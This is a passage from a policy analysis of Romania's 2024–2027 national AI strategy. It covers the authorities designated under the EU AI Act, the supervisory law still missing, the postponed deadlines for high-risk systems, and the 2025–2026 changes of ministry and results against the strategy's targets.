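Most EU countries have preferred existing regulators. The think tank interface counted 19 member states that had designated or proposed authorities by early 2026, and found that nearly all had divided market surveillance among several sectoral regulators. Only Poland and Lithuania chose a single body, and Poland decided to create a new one. Romania also turned to existing institutions. In March 2026 its data protection authority became responsible for high-risk AI in fields such as biometrics and migration, according to EUAA, the EU's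 asylum agency.

Dividing the Supervisory Authority's legal powers among existing sectoral regulators suits the EU AI Act better than it suits SN-IA. These regulators know their industries, and a bank supervisor is better placed than a small new office to judge an AI system for approving loans. However, the institutions behind a March 2026 memorandum by the Government of Romania (2026) include the central bank, the Labour Inspectorate and the naval authority, and none of them has an obvious reason to maintain a skills ontology or a national catalogue of AI incidents. If the Government divides the legal powers this way, it also has to reassign the strategy's other tasks, or no institution will be responsible for them.

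### EU law and the strategy's own commitments

Romania had to have a regulator, though it could choose the form. Article 70 of the EU AI Act obliges every member state to establish or designate national authorities, as Pinto (2025) explains in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* The Act also requires states to provide access to a regulatory sandbox and places duties directly on companies and public bodies. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. These duties would apply even if the Government repealed SN-IA.

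The ethics guide, the impact study, the vouchers, the Romanian register of certified applications and the disinformation centre are the strategy's own commitments, so Romania would not break the EU AI Act if the responsible institutions never delivered them. The strategy's principles also have little legal force, so someone who lost a benefit because of an algorithm would need to challenge the decision under the Act, data protection law or Romanian administrative law.

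The incident catalogue falls between the two. Reports that companies must file under the Act could supply some of its entries, but those reports concern serious incidents with high-risk systems. A fraud that used a cloned voice, for instance, might never be reported to the regulator that way. A useful national catalogue would therefore also need voluntary reports, press coverage or information from the police.

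### Security risks and general-purpose models

The adopted strategy goes furthest beyond the draft on national security. The draft encouraged investment in AI research relevant to defence. In the adopted text, measure 5.2.22 also aims to speed up the adoption of AI by institutions responsible for defence, public order and national security. A new measure, 5.2.25, tasks the Ministry of Internal Affairs with preventing, detecting and countering threats from AI to national security, including hostile interference and threats to critical digital infrastructure.

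None of the four defence and security measures involves the Supervisory Authority. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though it often classifies police use of AI as high-risk. The strategy promotes AI adoption by the intelligence services and the armed forces without assigning anyone to check that their systems respect its principles. Other laws and parliamentary committees may provide some control, and secrecy would make a public regulator's work difficult, but the strategy could at least have required an internal ethics review.

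The strategy has no measure on the most capable general-purpose models, the large systems that companies adapt for tasks from writing software to answering medical questions. The drafters mentioned text and image generators as sources of disinformation, noting in their proposed changes to the law that producing false content with such tools costs almost nothing. They finished writing in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

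The final Act has such rules, and the European Commission enforces them. This makes the omission easier to defend, since a Romanian regulator would have little power over a model developer in California or Hangzhou. But Romanian ministries, hospitals and banks can build services on these models, and someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough for each use. Measure 5.2.25 is broad enough to cover an AI-assisted cyberattack, but the strategy does not provide for testing models before the state relies on them, or for deciding what to do if a supplier withdraws a model or changes its behaviour.

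## 2025–2026: changes of ministry, the EU AI Act and results so far

In December 2024, five months after the government adopted SN-IA, Marcel Ciolacu's second cabinet took office and abolished MCID, the ministry in charge of the strategy. Digital policy and ADR went to the new Ministry of Economy, Digitalization, Entrepreneurship and Tourism (MEDAT), and research went to the education ministry. Bogdan Ivan, who had taken the strategy through consultation and adoption as research minister, became MEDAT's first minister.

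### Who coordinates the strategy

The OECD wrote in 2025 that MEDAT was to take over the presidency of the Interministerial Commission from MCID. It is unclear whether the government amended the Commission's founding act or let MEDAT inherit the post along with MCID's other digital duties. The database entry *Romania's National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence (SN-IA) 2024–2027*, which Romania's contact point updated on 28 July 2026, lists MEDAT as the ministry responsible for developing the strategy but a "Ministry for Communications and Information Society" as the one implementing it. Romania had a ministry of that name in the 2010s. MEDAT was still responsible for digitalization in October 2026, so the name is probably outdated, and MEDAT is the most likely chair of the Commission.

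Since the split, MEDAT's minister, as chair, has to negotiate over more of the strategy than MCID's minister did. Some of the 77 measures for which MCID had shared responsibility concern research, which MEDAT does not control, and the OECD expected a new National Authority for Research to coordinate part of that work. The one advantage is that the chair now monitors fewer of their own ministry's projects.

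In October 2026 a new government came close to making a much larger change. Luca Niculescu, then prime minister-designate, submitted a governing programme for 2026–2028 to parliament on 15 October. According to the text quoted in Agerpres' *Program de guvernare/Autoritatea pentru Digitalizarea României trece direct în subordinea prim-ministrului* (2026), the prime minister would take over political coordination of AI. ADR would move into the government's own staff, directly under the prime minister, and would propose the national direction on AI. It would also issue a compulsory opinion on every digital project in the central administration, whatever its funding source.

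The programme also strengthens the role of the committee on e-government and red tape, which the July 2023 draft had suggested as an alternative body for coordinating AI. The prime minister would chair its monthly meetings, its decisions would bind all ministries, and it would publish them within 48 hours. The Interministerial Commission has no known power of this kind.

Five days later, at its first meeting, the cabinet adopted an emergency ordinance that, according to Agerpres' *Ordonanță de urgență privind structura Cabinetului, adoptată de Guvern* (2026), created a delegate minister for digitalization and artificial intelligence inside MEDAT, working under MEDAT's minister. ADR stayed subordinate to MEDAT, with the delegate minister coordinating it. The post went to Bogdan Dumitru, whom Agerpres' *Costinel Bogdan Dumitru (independent), învestit ministru delegat pentru Digitalizare și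 Inteligență Artificială* (2026) lists as an independent. The move to Victoria Palace that Dumitrescu had reported that month was a commitment in the programme, which the ordinance did not carry out.

Corina Vasile, executive director of the software industry employers' association ANIS, responded at once in *Cine răspunde pentru digitalizare?* (Vasile, 2026). She wrote that companies had been asking for years who was responsible for digitalizing the state. She credited the programme with the most explicit answer so far but objected that the first ordinance gave a different one. The government's press release on the ordinance sets out the new posts without explaining the difference.

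The ordinance has the advantage of giving AI policy a minister who can work on it full-time, and the government could still move ADR later. But a delegate minister under a line minister has even less standing than MCID's minister had to settle a dispute with the finance or education ministry. Dumitru would be a natural choice to chair the Commission's meetings, though whether he does is unconfirmed.

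### The Commission's record

It remains unconfirmed whether the Commission has met, adopted rules of procedure or approved any monitoring reports since July 2024. If the adopted strategy kept the draft's six-monthly cycle, the Commission should have approved at least three reports by the autumn of 2026. The government broke up MCID at a bad time, just as the first half-year of implementation was ending.

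The evidence on evaluation is firmer. In July 2026 Romania's contact point told the OECD that a monitoring mechanism existed and that an evaluation of the strategy was planned but had not yet taken place. The draft had called for an independent evaluation every year, so two years after adoption, either the adopted strategy had dropped that requirement or the Commission had missed it at least once. Either way, an evaluation that starts in 2027 will leave almost no time to change the strategy.

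Niculescu's programme includes a tougher check, though it would apply to digitalization in general. Independent auditors would give each ministry and agency a public score every year, and the government would gradually link budgets to these scores.

### Authorities for the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act set a deadline for choosing the regulator that SN-IA had left undefined. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. They also had to name a single point of contact and notify the European Commission of their rules on penalties. Romania missed the deadline for all of these requirements, as the government acknowledged in the memorandum of 12 March 2026 published by ANCOM.

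The memorandum settled the old question of whether to create a new regulator. The drafters of 2023 had leaned towards one. The government of Ilie Bolojan concluded that the economy did not allow for new institutions, and proposed sharing the work among existing ones:

| Institution | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| ANCOM, the communications regulator | Market surveillance and single point of contact; radio equipment |
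| National Bank and Financial Supervisory Authority | High-risk AI in financial services |
| Data protection authority | High-risk AI in policing, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes |
| Labour Inspectorate | AI in machinery, protective equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres |
| Consumer protection authority | AI in toys and, with ANCOM, radio equipment |
| Naval Authority | AI in recreational boats |
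| State inspectorate for boilers and lifting equipment | AI in lifts, cableways, pressure equipment and gas appliances |
| Medicines and medical devices agency | AI in medical devices and diagnostic tests |
| ADR | Notifying authority |

The National Cyber Security Directorate would support all of these authorities on security. The maker of a factory robot would deal with the Labour Inspectorate, and a company selling recruitment software would presumably deal with ANCOM, which has the general role. This division follows the Act, under which the authority that already supervises a regulated product generally also supervises the AI inside it.

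The government judged that ANCOM met "some of the conditions", such as independence, but would need enough money, equipment and staff, in a field where private employers compete hard for specialists. The later governing programme promises competitive pay for a limited number of technical posts in connection with ADR, but the same passage contains nothing for ANCOM and the other regulators, which face the same competition for specialists.

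ADR's proposed role raises a different difficulty, because the Act requires these authorities to work independently and impartially. ADR is subordinate to a ministry and runs the state's digital projects, and the minister who coordinates it wants public institutions to use more AI. As notifying authority, ADR would oversee the certifiers rather than the AI systems, which reduces the risk of a conflict of interest. But if ADR supplied a system that needed outside certification, the certifier would depend on ADR for its own approval.

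The memorandum covers only duties under EU law. It does not reassign the other tasks that SN-IA gives the planned Supervisory Authority, so there is still no existing institution responsible for them.

#### The missing law

A memorandum cannot give a regulator new powers. Romania's constitution requires an organic law to establish an autonomous administrative authority, and such a law needs a majority of all members in each chamber. The Constitutional Court has extended this requirement to the authority's essential tasks. The government therefore formed a working group under its general secretariat to draft a law naming the authorities, defining their powers and setting penalties. It called for the work to start as quickly as possible but set no deadline.

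The government decided in March to designate the data protection authority, and EUAA records the designation as already made, but the authority could not act on it. ANCOM explained in July 2026 that the law was still being drafted and that neither ANCOM nor the other institutions could inspect or punish anyone under the Act until the law was in force. In the meantime, ANCOM helped draft the law and informed the public. In November it was drawing attention to a European Commission consultation on a questionnaire for assessing the effects of high-risk AI on fundamental rights, according to Curierul Național's *Comisia Europeană consultă modelul de chestionar pentru evaluarea impactului asupra drepturilor fundamentale* (2026). The last clear reports on the law's status date from the summer, and it is unconfirmed whether the law has been adopted since.

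### Rules without a Romanian enforcer

On 2 August 2026 the Act's transparency rules took effect. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Two days later, Iorgoveanu (2026), in *AI Act, european law without "teeth” in Romania*, criticised the state for a supervisory structure that existed "more on paper". ANCOM had in effect conceded this in its July statement, but said that the obligations applied anyway and that companies should continue preparing to meet them.

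The gap is only partial, as Iorgoveanu also explains. The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises companies that develop general-purpose models, the applications those companies build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, if a chatbot used by a Romanian customer hides the fact that it is a machine, the AI Office can act when the developer of the underlying model also runs the chatbot. If a local software firm built the chatbot for an online shop using another company's model, the case belongs to a Romanian authority, and no Romanian authority can yet impose the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

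The Act's bans on the most harmful practices, such as systems that exploit a person's age or disability, have applied since February 2025 and have the same problem. Two more bans, which began on 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent. The police can still pursue people who break Romanian criminal law with such tools, but Romania has no regulator able to take the tools off the market.

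### The new dates for high-risk systems

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act rules that matter most to SN-IA's certification plans. The amending regulation makes targeted changes to address problems in applying the Act, including the late designation of national authorities and a lack of technical standards for high-risk systems (Council of the EU, 2026). Governments that were slow to designate authorities, including Romania's, therefore contributed to the delay.

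High-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring, education and public benefits must now comply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, has until 2 August 2028.

The July 2023 draft aimed for 200 certified applications and 50 accredited auditors in 2027, the last year of SN-IA. Under the original timetable, the rules would have been compulsory for developers in the listed fields for the last 17 months of the strategy, but they will now be compulsory for only the last four weeks. Demand for certificates will be lower than even this suggests, because outside assessment is mainly for AI in regulated products, and the deadline for these falls seven months after the strategy ends.

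An organisation can certify systems under the Act only after the notifying authority has approved it, and ADR cannot start approving anyone before parliament passes the law. Some companies will certify early to reassure customers or avoid a rush, and Romania could run a voluntary scheme, but with these dates the already doubtful target of 200 is very unlikely to be met. Fifty auditors is more plausible, since universities and professional bodies can train people before the rules apply, although someone still has to accredit them.

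The delay helps Romania in one respect, by giving parliament another 16 months to create working supervision before the listed high-risk systems must comply. But people affected by those systems have less protection in the meantime. A city hall that buys software in early 2027 to rank applications for social assistance will not yet have to assess its effects on fundamental rights under the Act. Data protection law will still apply and may require an assessment of the risks to applicants' personal data, but this is narrower than an assessment of whether the ranking is fair.

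### Results against the 2025 targets

None of the four governance indicators can show whether the strategy's governance was on course in 2025. Their target values are known only from the July 2023 draft.

| Indicator | Draft's 2025 target | Result | Prospect for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness rank | None | No target to compare with | Target of 53rd; Romania was 58th in 2022 |
| Annual investment in AI | $300 million | Unconfirmed | Target of $400 million |
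| Certified AI applications | 0 | Met automatically | Target of 200 very unlikely |
| Accredited AI auditors | 0 | Met automatically | Target of 50 depends on the new law |

The readiness rank will be easy to check in 2027, since Oxford Insights publishes it. Investment will be harder to check, because a fair comparison needs a 2025 figure calculated the same way as AI Watch's for 2019, and an estimate from an industry association or a consultancy would probably count different things. The nine market surveillance authorities in the government's proposal have no instruction to count certified applications or accredited auditors.

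### Calls for another strategy

On 19 November 2026, President Nicușor Dan told the Digital Governance Summit in Bucharest that the Romanian state lacked an AI strategy, although SN-IA had more than a year left. Antipa (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, reports that he also called the past year's progress insufficient and wanted public institutions to work better with private specialists. According to Oancea (2026), in *Nicușor Dan consideră că statul român are nevoie de o strategie*, he was confident that a strategy would follow.

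Taken literally, the president's statement was wrong. He may have meant a plan for the state's own use of AI rather than the whole country's, but SN-IA has measures on that too. Perhaps he knew of them and thought they amounted to nothing. All of these readings reflect poorly on the strategy. The Presidential Administration had helped run the commission meant to coordinate the strategy's drafting, yet two years after its adoption the president spoke as though it did not exist.

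Dumitru's priorities at the same summit were more practical. In Agerpres' *Ministru-delegat Digitalizare & AI* (2026), he proposed that the state license AI models or adapt existing ones, run them itself, and supply them to institutions as a service. He suspected that many officials already use "shadow AI", tools their employers have not approved, and he did not blame them. He defined digital sovereignty as the ability to change supplier when a technology stops meeting the country's needs. He also warned that foreign services might be cut off, a situation for which SN-IA has no measure. He would also like Romania to build its own frontier model, which he admitted was "madness" and compared to building another People's House, Nicolae Ceaușescu's huge palace in Bucharest.

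A central service could improve oversight as well as convenience. The state could test a model once before thousands of officials relied on it, keep records of its use, and decide which tasks were off limits. The ethics guide and impact-assessment tools in SN-IA would be an obvious starting point for the rules this would require, but the Agerpres report mentions neither.

The president had wanted a strategy, but six days later Dumitru, the minister responsible for AI, argued at a World Bank conference for moving on from strategies to an administration that performs well (Curierul Național, *Ministrul Bogdan Dumitru, la conferința Grupului Băncii Mondiale*, 2026). Neither a formal revision of SN-IA nor a successor has been confirmed. The most likely starting point is the governing programme, under which ADR is to propose a national direction on AI that includes an "agentic state", presumably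 one in which AI systems carry out administrative tasks with little supervision.
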